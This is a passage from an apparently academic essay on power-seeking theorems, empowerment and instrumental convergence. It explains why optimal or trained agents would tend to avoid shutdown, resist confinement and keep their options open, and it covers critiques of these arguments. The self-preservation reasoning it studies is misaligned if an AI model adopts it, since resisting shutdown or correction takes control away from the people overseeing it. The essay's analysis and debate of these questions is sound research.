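| After swapping A and D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Right |

If left is best for a goal, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a goal for which right is best. Repeating the swap restores the original, so two different left goals never become the same right goal. There are therefore at least as many right goals as left goals, whatever the four rewards are. Swapping A's reward with C's or D's instead gives two more right goals for each left goal. These are all different because each swap puts the highest reward in a different place, so the six left goals give 18 right goals.

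Turner and colleagues use "most" in a weaker sense than this example suggests. They say right is better than left for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations make right strictly better as make left strictly better. An exact tie would satisfy this definition, so they add a condition that rules out a tie in every orbit, roughly that the right-hand side offers some worthwhile option with no counterpart on the left.

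They also conjectured that if going right led to 500 times as many options, it would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this. If the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, each built from different states, then choosing the larger set is at least as good for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. At the fork, n is 3, which gives the 18 out of 24.

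These results treat every permutation as equally important, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, because AI designers try to specify good reward functions.

### The theorems and shutdown

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 compares two actions that an agent could take in the same state. It mainly requires that the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after the other, meaning that some swap of states turns every future on the smaller side into a future on the larger side. If the agent also cannot return to its starting state after taking the smaller-side action, the larger side has more POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If the agent can reach the states on either side only through these two actions or equivalent ones, the larger side is also optimal for most reward functions. Both conclusions hold at every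 discount rate.

For example, an agent crossing a room could break a vase or leave it alone. Breaking it strictly reduces what the agent can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away, even though nobody told the agent anything about vases.

The fork doesn't quite meet the main condition. The agent reaches A in one step but needs two steps to reach B, C or D, so an impatient agent might go left just to get a reward sooner. It goes left whenever A's reward is greater than γ times the best reward on the right. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this happens with probability 1 − 3γ/4. An agent with a γ of 1/2 goes left with probability 5/8, and going right is more likely only when γ is above 2/3. If the agent could also stay at the junction and collect a reward there, the timing would match and the proposition would apply.

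Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem because it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Such an agent's average reward depends only on its destination, which is either a state where it stays or a cycle it repeats. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining worthwhile destinations, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the larger set. The fork meets these conditions, because swapping A with B turns the one destination on the left into one of the three on the right.

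Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then across reward functions, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often as staying in the first state. If it can reach two or more others, ending up elsewhere is optimal more often. A cleaning robot that could stop anywhere in a room will probably not settle on one particular floor tile, though it may roll over that tile on its way.

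Shutdown is a special case because Turner and colleagues represent it as a terminal state, which the agent never leaves, whatever action it takes. The agent therefore has only one possible future after shutdown, while it can reach many destinations if it stays on. If its best destination is any of those, it has to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost ends up on one "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

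A reward function can still give shutdown the highest score, as it may for a robot whose goal is a silent building. But for every goal like that, there is a matching one that gives the high score to an outcome the robot can reach only while it is running. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this is a tendency across possible objectives, not a fact about any particular agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't establish a strong enough thesis to support the argument for existential risk.

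An optimal agent doesn't always go where it would have the most options. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another with a POWER of 2/3. An agent can reach every end state from the first that it can reach from the second, plus one more. But going through the first is a detour for most goals, so the agent does it only if it wants the extra end state. With uniform rewards, that happens one time in three.

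### Whose uncertainty it is

In the power-seeking theorems the observer is uncertain, whereas in the theory of option value the agent is. The agent in the theorems knows its reward function and how its surroundings work from the start. If it wants B, it goes right because B is there, and it would still go right if C and D didn't exist.

We could tell the two kinds of agent apart by offering to pay them to let us brick up the doors to C and D. An agent that already knows it wants B should accept any payment. For an agent that will learn its rewards only at the junction, the value of the right-hand path would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, so it should refuse anything less than 1/4. A person who feels reactance might refuse both offers, even if she had never intended to use either door.

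This difference limits the parallel between the theorems and reactance. Someone who watched a thousand agents with random known goals reach the fork would see about 750 go right, and might conclude that these agents like having a choice, though none of them values it. Under the theorems, the warehouse robot also has no new reason to keep open a door that its task never involves.

An agent with a known goal does have a reason to protect the options it intends to use. For nearly every goal, these include staying switched on and being able to move around. We should therefore expect such an agent to behave most like a person with reactance when someone tries to turn it off or confine it, and least like one when someone removes an option it doesn't intend to use, such as the tenant's roof.

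The two kinds of uncertainty coincide when the agent knows no more about its goal than the observer does and expects to learn it before it has to choose an end state. The right-hand path is then worth 3/4 to the agent, which equals the junction's POWER. If the agent is patient enough to ignore the extra step, it will always go right, instead of three times out of four.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models this situation as a game between a person and an AI. The AI starts acting before it knows its objective, which the person communicates later. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, so it has its own reason to keep open the options that the person may ask for.

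Turner also proposes a method for cases where the designers may have specified the wrong objective. The agent receives its usual reward for a task, minus a penalty for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. In his experiments in small grid worlds, this made agents more conservative even when he generated the other tasks at random. He hopes that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can also still pursue the right one. The designers, who are uncertain about the objective, deliberately make the agent preserve options on their behalf.

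An agent can also be sure of its final goal without knowing which means it will need. Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver whatever parcels arrive, but doesn't know which door tomorrow's parcels must go through. It is in the same position as the landowner, even though its final goal never changes. Turner and colleagues' theorems can cover such a robot because they allow an action's outcome to depend on chance. For agents in the real world, this uncertainty is probably the most common reason to keep an unused option.

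A learning system might also learn from people to keep its options open. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an AI that mistakes a human's instrumental goals for final ones. A system that made this mistake about people who keep options open for later use could come to treat open options as a final goal. It would then refuse to give up an option it was never going to use, even for a generous payment.

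### Power as a range of possible outcomes

Turner and colleagues study agents that pursue a sum or long-run average of rewards from the states they visit, a fairly specific kind of goal. Tarsney uses a more general model, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices and its goal can be any scoring of the final outcomes. He measures the agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. To represent ignorance of the agent's goal, he treats all outcomes alike and allows any scoring of them except complete indifference.

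Tarsney first proves that such an agent will more often than not choose a position that offers everything another offers and more. Suppose the junction had a fourth door, leading to A. Going right would then be at least as good as going left for every goal, if we ignore the extra step. An agent that wants A wouldn't care which way it went, and if it tossed a coin, the overall chance of going right would rise from 3/4 to 7/8.

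The result is stronger when the better position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose an agent can aim for any one of three outcomes, with a 60% chance of getting it and a 20% chance of getting each of the others. More computing power would raise its chance of success to 90% and lower the chance of each other outcome to 5%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would then want the computing power and would give up at least a little to get it, so an observer can predict this without averaging over goals.

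Survival comes close to satisfying these conditions. An agent that stays alive can still do nothing, so it loses almost no possibilities by surviving. The same is true of free information, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned, which is also why quasi-option value can never be negative.

Real choices are seldom that simple, since most actions close some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For instance, an agent facing four equally likely outcomes might have to choose between ruling one out, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance, and raising the chance of one to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

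An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be satisfied instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should make that outcome more likely, because a 1/2 chance is better than a 1/3 chance. Both actions give the agent some control, but we can't say which gives it more without knowing what sort of goal it has.

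Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive. If agents instead live among many others, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other things they might want, convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

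### Agents that are not optimal

Optimal policies are useful for proving theorems, but few real agents follow them. Turner and Tadepalli asked which other decision rules would produce the same tendency, and identified a property they call retargetability. A decision rule takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to choose from the first set, some rearrangement of that setting would lead it to choose from the second. If each such setting has n rearrangements that do this, and they are all different, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The proof uses the same kind of counting as at the fork.

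Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man who can be killed by a ghost, get a cherry or get an apple. The three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible arrangements. They compare four decision rules across all six.

| How the agent decides | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
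| Takes the outcome with the lowest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random, but strongly favours higher scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes that score at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that tries to get the worst possible outcome survives just as often as one that tries to get the best. Both tend to survive because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive and the agent's choice depends only on the scores. The agent doesn't have to value life or even pursue a goal sensibly. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the available outcomes has this tendency.

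A rule that always heads for the ghost, whatever the scores, isn't retargetable. An inherited drive to resist confinement would also be a fixed response, but it would make an animal protect its options, even when its current goals gave it no reason to.

It also matters whether the agent is choosing between outcomes or between actions. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player starts on a platform and has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless he climbs down the ladder. If an agent scores the five actions and takes the one with the highest score, under most ways of assigning those scores it will choose one of the other four and die. If it scores the situations it could end up in, it will usually climb down, because climbing down leads to many more of them.

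An agent therefore has to be capable enough to find out where its actions lead. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the game's first room, whatever the rewards. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better, and different rewards could probably send its agents to many different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm is more useful if people can direct it to many different tasks. This is probably the best argument for expecting the tendency to grow with capability, but so far it rests on a plausible idea about usefulness and a few examples from games.

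Limited agents also have less power than POWER implies. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They describe an environment with two easily reached end states on the left and three end states on the right. The agent can reach two of the three on the right only by finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number.

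With uniformly distributed rewards, the starting point has an expected value of 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found the three easy end states, and 5/6 for one that knows about all five. The agent that knows about three has more usable options on the left, even though the right formally offers more, so we should expect it to protect the options it knows how to use. Similarly, in Brehm's theory, people feel reactance only about freedoms they know about and feel able to exercise.

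### Goals that training leaves open

Developers reward some behaviours and not others, which rules out many goals, so a trained agent's goal isn't drawn at random from every possible reward function. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the tendency to avoid shutdown would persist after training.

The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

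Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation where one of its actions would shut it down. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there came up in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping rewards among them produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can return to certain other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown pays 5 and one of those states pays 3 per visit, with all future visits together worth 1.5 visits after discounting. The agent compares 5 with 4.5 and lets itself be shut down. If we swap the two rewards, it compares 3 with 7.5 and avoids shutdown. If n states can be swapped with shutdown in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least 90%.

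Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. They call this a simplifying assumption, and the prediction depends heavily on it. If training tends to produce simple goals, for example, or goals that resemble the intended one, the share could differ greatly from the actual chance that an agent avoids shutdown. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it is patient and that no reward is negative.

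The assumption that the new situation is completely separate from training may be just as important. If developers switched a robot off every evening during training and rewarded it for cooperating, shutdown would be a state the robot had learned about, and many of the swapped goals would no longer fit its training.

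## Empowerment: making the range of options itself the goal

The agents in the power-seeking theorems protect their options because doing so helps them reach some other goal. A designer could leave out that goal and score each state by how much the agent can do from it. An agent built to seek high scores would protect its options for their own sake, without evolution having shaped it to do so.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a score of this kind in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). Salge, Glackin and Polani write in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that part of the aim was to unify drives that look unrelated. For example, making money, leading a gang and keeping one's blood sugar steady all give a creature more control over its surroundings. The 2014 paper also quotes a maxim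 of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

Salge and colleagues distinguish the motive behind an animal's behaviour from the evolutionary reason the animal has that motive. For example, an animal could act from a wish for control, and have that wish because it helped its ancestors reproduce. Designers can give a robot the same motive without that evolutionary history.

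### Control in bits

Empowerment is the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. Mutual information is how much learning one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose a robot has a switch that controls a lamp, and chooses "on" or "off" with equal chances. If the switch always works, anyone who sees the lamp learns what the robot chose, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the robot does, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp does the opposite of what the robot chose one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

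The answer also depends on how the robot chooses. If it always picks "on", the lamp reveals nothing about its choice, however good the switch is. Empowerment avoids this problem by using whichever mix of actions would carry the most information:

empowerment = max I(A; S′).

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting from the current state, where n is the agent's horizon, and S′ is what the agent observes after the last action. I is the mutual information between A and S′, and the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel.

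Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from a given state. A switch that a robot could use adds to the robot's empowerment even if the robot never touches it. An agent that pursues empowerment works out how much it could do from each state within reach, then heads for the state with the highest empowerment.

The formula is simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has only one result. Nothing about S′ remains uncertain once A is known, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about S′, which is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ N, where N is the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

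Suppose the robot is on a large open grid. At each step it can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Starting square | Squares reachable in one step | Empowerment | Squares reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
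| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The robot would therefore leave the corner and head for open floor. At the fork it would go right, because it can reach three end states in one step from the junction (1.58 bits), while at A it can only stay where it is (0 bits). The power-seeking theorems predict that about three quarters of agents with random goals go right, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment always does. Such an agent also avoids shutdown whenever it can foresee and prevent it, because its empowerment after shutdown would be 0 bits.

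Salge and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world of blocks, inspired by the video game Minecraft, that an agent could rearrange. The agent rebuilt its surroundings even though it had no task. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures, and an agent facing hazards changed the world in ways that kept it alive and gave it access to more of the world. These simulations were simple and exploratory, and the agent had an exact model of its world from the start, but they show that designers can get an agent to preserve its options by making that its goal.

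### What counts as an option

A warehouse robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to keep a door unlocked even if it has never used it. Suppose the robot can reach 12 places on its own side of the door within its horizon, and four more beyond it. Locking the door reduces its empowerment from log₂ 16, which is 4 bits, to log₂ 12, which is about 3.58 bits. The robot loses 0.42 bits even if its deliveries never go through the door. If it could reach 1,000 places on its own side, losing the same four would reduce its empowerment by less than 0.01 bits. The loss depends on the share of its options that locking the door removes, and Brehm's theory makes a similar prediction about reactance.

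The loss also depends on the horizon. If the robot looks only two steps ahead and the door is ten steps away, locking the door doesn't change the robot's empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example in which looking only one step ahead misses an option entirely. An agent presses one of two buttons, twice, and at the end sees only whether the two presses were different. Neither press has a visible effect by itself, so the one-step empowerment is zero each time. But the agent completely controls the final result, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

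A longer horizon needs far more computation. The robot on the grid has 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten actions, but they lead to only 221 squares. Salge and colleagues therefore let their agent try a random sample of sequences and count the different states it finds. The agent protects the options it has found, but it may let somebody close one it missed.

Designers also choose what the agent observes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of empowerment, using a sensor that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A robot that senses only its location will try to keep many places within reach, but if it senses only the lamp, it will try to stay near the switch.

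Empowerment also depends on the precision of the sensor. A dial that the robot can set to any whole degree gives it 8.49 bits of empowerment. If the robot can set and read the dial to a tenth of a degree, the figure rises to 11.81 bits, though the dial may be no more useful to anyone. With perfect precision the figure would be infinite, so researchers working with continuous quantities add noise or limit the range of the actions. An agent that seeks empowerment doesn't need to be given a task, but its designers still decide which differences in the world count as options.

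### Varied futures and controlled futures

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), a force that pushes a system towards states from which its possible future paths are most varied. They measured this variety by entropy, the uncertainty about which path the system will take. In one simulation, a particle in a box drifted to the middle. In another, a cart moved back and forth until the pole hinged to it swung up and balanced. Nobody had given either system a goal. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested a general link between intelligence and maximising entropy.

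Kappen (2013) objects in *Comment* that the force would be zero under simple conditions. If a particle moves left or right at each step on the toss of a coin, each toss adds one bit of uncertainty about its path, so ten steps add ten bits wherever the particle starts. No starting point offers more varied futures than another, so no force acts on the particle. Kappen shows that the same holds whenever time runs in discrete steps and the noise is the same in every state. In continuous time the entropy can depend on the starting state, but it then also depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify. He suggests that the force they reported may come from a term that penalizes controlling the system. If he is right, variety alone doesn't explain why the pole ends up balanced.

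Entropy is also a poor measure of options because it includes variety that the agent cannot control. If a landlord moved a tenant to a randomly chosen flat every week, her path would have high entropy, but her empowerment over where she lives would be zero because she would have no choice. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects the two ideas by generalising empowerment. One special case resembles a causal entropic force in which the agent chooses only the first action, and the variation it cannot control drops out of the calculation. Kiefer (2025) notes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that empowerment requires both variety and control.

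### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Empowerment and POWER (how well an optimal agent could do, averaged over many reward functions) both rank the junction above A, but they grow very differently as the number of options increases. The table uses the same random rewards as the fork and assumes the agent can reach each end state in one step.

| End states within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
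| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.889 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Each doubling of the number of end states adds one bit of empowerment, but less POWER than the last. An agent that maximises empowerment would keep collecting options long after they stopped helping much with a typical goal.

Turner and colleagues describe cases where the disagreement is sharper, including one where a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. A building with a central hall and three rooms would have this property if the agent had to return to the hall after every visit to a room. From the hall, the agent could be in any of three rooms after one step, which gives 1.58 bits. After two steps it could only be back in the hall, which gives 0 bits. The hall's empowerment would keep alternating between these values as the horizon grew,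 so it never settles on a long-run value. The hall's POWER, however, converges to 5/8 as the agent becomes more patient, because the agent spends half its time in its favourite room, worth 3/4 on average, and half in the hall, worth 1/2.

Turner and colleagues' other example compares two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, though one of them gives the agent more control over its route. An agent passes through one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two exits. In the first building, the left room leads only to the left exit and the right room only to the right exit. In the second, each room leads to both exits. In either building, the agent can reach two rooms after one step and two exits after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But if there is one reward in the left room and another at the right exit, the agent can collect both in the second building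 and only one in the first. POWER reflects this difference because it includes the rewards an agent collects on the way.

Both problems arise because the original definition depends only on where the agent is at the horizon. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring how much information the actions carry about the whole path could fix them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, and also lets the agent choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, instead of fixing the whole sequence in advance. Under this definition, the first building has two paths and an empowerment of 1 bit, and the second has four paths and an empowerment of 2 bits.

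Their definition still contains no goal, and they give an example of how much this can matter. A person has one of four possible goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for her over the next three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits in total. The second lets her achieve whichever of the four goals she has at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. A robot designed to maximise her empowerment would give her the board of switches, even though it can't help her achieve any of her goals.

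POWER could lead to the same mistake if every setting of the switches were as likely to carry a reward as her real goals. But whoever calculates POWER chooses which reward functions to average over, and can limit them to ones that reward things a person might want. With empowerment, the only way to use that information is through the choice of sensor.

The board is a contrived case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states in each environment by the person's empowerment, and again by a score based on how reliably she could achieve her possible goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical order. Every outcome here was a possible goal, so no useless switches inflated the empowerment figures. Agreement could be much worse in a world with many controllable details that nobody cares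 about.

### Keeping options without using them

Suppose the agent at the junction can wait there without penalty. Waiting adds a fourth outcome to B, C and D, so the junction now has an empowerment of 2 bits, while every end state still has 0. Three agents that had all gone right at the fork would now behave differently from one another. They would also differ in how they respond to the earlier offer to pay them for letting us brick up the doors to C and D.

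| What the agent is after | What it does at the junction | How it responds to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| End state B, which it already knows it wants | Goes to B at once | Accepts any payment |
| The best end state, once it learns the rewards | Waits for the news, then goes to the best one | Refuses anything below 1/4 |
| Empowerment alone | Waits for good | Refuses unless the payment opens at least as many options elsewhere |

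The first two agents treat options as means to a goal and give them up when the goal requires it. The third agent has no reason to give up options except to gain more, for example by leaving a small room through a one-way door into a large hall. Once it is in the best position it can find, it has no reason to leave.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), simulated agents that maximised empowerment tended to stay at one of two food sources, where they had more control. Belikov warns that such an agent might become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to manipulate and gives immediate, predictable results. By the definition of empowerment, the agent only needs to stay within reach of the switch. But developers often train agents with an approximation that rewards the information carried by the actions they actually take,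 which would give the agent a reason to keep flipping the switch.

Belikov proposes limiting the agent's energy as a remedy. Each action would use some energy, and an agent running low would lose reliable control of its movements, which would lower its empowerment. It would therefore have to leave the switch from time to time to recharge. Such an agent might seem to have finding food as its goal, but it would seek food only because food keeps its options open. Belikov presents this as a proposed experiment, so we don't yet know how well it would work.

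Other researchers have changed the objective so that agents use their options. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) introduced the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varying its actions and the states it visits over time. Such an agent also avoids death, because death would end that variety. Kiefer describes simulations in which agents of this kind explored aggressively while seeming to pursue goals. These agents use options for the sake of using them and pursue a goal such as eating only to keep moving, so they don't treat options as a means in the ordinary sense either.

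Designers can also add empowerment to an ordinary reward, so that the agent values options for their own sake, to a limited degree, and still acts on its other goals. Suppose each bit of empowerment is worth 0.3 points per step. Waiting at the junction, which offers two bits, then gives the agent 0.6 points per step. A patient agent stays if the best end state gives 0.5 points per step and leaves if it gives 0.9.

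People are more like this mixed agent than like one that pursues empowerment alone. They marry, sell houses and choose careers, all of which close off options. But they also defend freedoms they have no plans to use, as the tenant did with her roof. If she wants open options partly for their own sake, she has a reason to object to the lock even if she doesn't expect a hot night in August. Salge and colleagues cite experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration, which at least suggests that people notice how much control they have.

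Reactance nevertheless differs from a desire for empowerment in much the same ways as it does from option value. An agent that maximises empowerment would work as hard to gain a new option as to keep an existing one of the same worth, and it wouldn't care who or what had blocked an option. It also wouldn't be more inclined to take an option because somebody had forbidden it.

An angry forager may need only a few quick signs of danger, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment needs a model of what its actions would lead to, and has to work out how many different outcomes it could bring about. It is designed to do this without considering what its options are for.

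## The case that capability alone does not bring option-keeping

An agent that maximises empowerment keeps its options open because somebody gave it that objective. If an agent has neither that objective nor an inherited drive to keep its options open, the main reason to expect it to do so is that options help with most goals. Critics of this idea mostly accept the mathematics of the power-seeking theorems, but they doubt that real agents, however capable, will have the goals and circumstances that make open options worth the trade-offs.

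### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that artificial intelligence never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. Intelligence, they write, "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it" (quoted in Turing Post's summary of the article). They also hold that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

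Stuart Russell replied in a public debate that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In Parlons Futur's repost of the exchange, he said the robot needs only the goal of fetching the coffee, not hatred, a desire for power or a built-in survival instinct. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

Russell could accept that intelligence supplies means rather than goals. A more intelligent robot should then be better at finding means to its goal, and staying switched on is one of them. The evolutionary argument therefore rules out an inherited drive in machines but not an instrumental reason to stay on, though that reason lasts only until the robot has delivered the coffee.

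Turner later reviewed the debate on his website, TurnTrout. He often agreed with Russell and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he complained that everybody had missed the real question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal for an agent, or that the agent learns to seek it, given what we believe about its objective. Those two probabilities could be very different.

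Supporters of LeCun and Zador can answer the second part by pointing out that people select which AI systems survive. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development to domestication, because designers, consumers and regulators make that choice, and at present they mostly want friendly and cooperative systems. But they also want systems that finish their work. A delivery robot that lets anyone shut it in a cupboard is a poor product, so commercial selection could favour some kinds of option-keeping while discouraging others.

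### Counting goals and predicting them

In the power-seeking theorems, every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, though they acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

Thorstad considers this gap between counting and predicting a serious problem. He imagines that he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values the first outcome at 1 and the second at −100, and swapping the two values would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would have the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning his four values to the four outcomes. Nobody would conclude that he has a three in four chance of committing a crime. His values came from his genes and upbringing, and had little to do with the number of crimes open to him.

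Thorstad argues that an agent whose values favour shutdown will act on those values, even though most rearrangements of them would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such rearrangements would matter only if training could easily have produced them.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this when they warned that even careful designers may find it hard to specify reward functions that don't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar offer a second reply in their work on trained agents, which counts only the goals that fit an agent's training. Just as Thorstad's upbringing taught him about old ladies, an agent's training may settle what it does in familiar situations, in which case the count applies only to what training has left open.

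Thorstad thinks training leaves less open as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise a disastrous reading of its instructions, which a simple game-playing agent could not do. The answer is weaker evidence about what such a system would do while carrying out a long task, because answering correctly didn't require the model to give anything up.

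Turner also came to doubt the link between reward functions and trained agents. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that rewards during training shape how an agent makes decisions, but need not become what the agent is trying to get. If so, an average over reward functions isn't an average over the goals of trained agents. His work with Tadepalli avoids part of the problem because it covers many agents that don't behave optimally. But those agents must still be retargetable, and whether they are depends on the training method.

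Tarsney replies that exact probabilities may not matter to anyone worried about catastrophe, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular agent will keep its options open. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real agents' goals are anything like random.

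### What the goal is about

Thorstad has another objection that holds even if goals are random. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to one of three other end states. Shutdown is best in a quarter of the arrangements of rewards. Now suppose that nine harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, replace the shutdown state. The agent counts sheep in each one and can move between them but never leave. The best of the 12 end states is then in Dreamland for three quarters of the arrangements. The same kind of counting argument that implied resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents will choose to count sheep forever.

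Anyone who trusts the number of states should therefore welcome Dreamland as an easy safety measure. Thorstad has some sympathy with the view that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all nine states about equally, but that view no longer relies on the number of states. Counting can't settle whether to treat the states as nine or one, because that depends on whether the agent's goal distinguishes one kind of sheep-counting from another.

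A defender of the theorems can say that most goals people would recognise don't draw that distinction. They concern things like parcels, buildings or patients, which an active agent can affect and an idle one can't. This seems a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about the content of goals.

The tendency to keep options open can disappear if goals cover everything the agent does along the way. Suppose a robot makes three moves, each either left or right. The first move takes it into either a corridor or a cupboard that locks behind it. In the corridor, the other two moves take it to one of four rooms. In the cupboard, those moves only wave its left or right arm.

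| What the goal scores | Possibilities in the cupboard | Possibilities by the corridor | Random goals that favour the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot ends up | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The whole record of its moves | 4 | 4 | 50% |

If the goal depends only on where the robot ends up, four of the five possible end points can be reached only through the corridor. But there are eight possible records, and half of them begin in the cupboard, so the corridor has no such advantage when the goal depends on the whole record. Adding the robot's observations to the record makes no difference, because each series of moves leads to only one series of observations. In any predictable world where the agent always has the same number of moves available, each first move leaves the same number of records open. Random goals over complete records therefore give the agent no reason to avoid confinement.

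These random goals are strange, however, because nearly all of them treat a wave of the left arm as at least as important as the difference between being in a cupboard and being in a room. If a company trains a robot to deliver parcels and it reliably does so by many different routes, the robot is probably not following a random goal about arm movements. Agents with goals about results do tend to keep their options open.

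Some goals sensibly concern the agent's own conduct. An agent might dislike breaking rules or seeking power, even when doing so would get it what it wants. Tarsney accepts that, because of such goals, we can never be certain that an agent will seek power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. Developers usually do know something about the agent, because they can train it to dislike some ways of gaining power.

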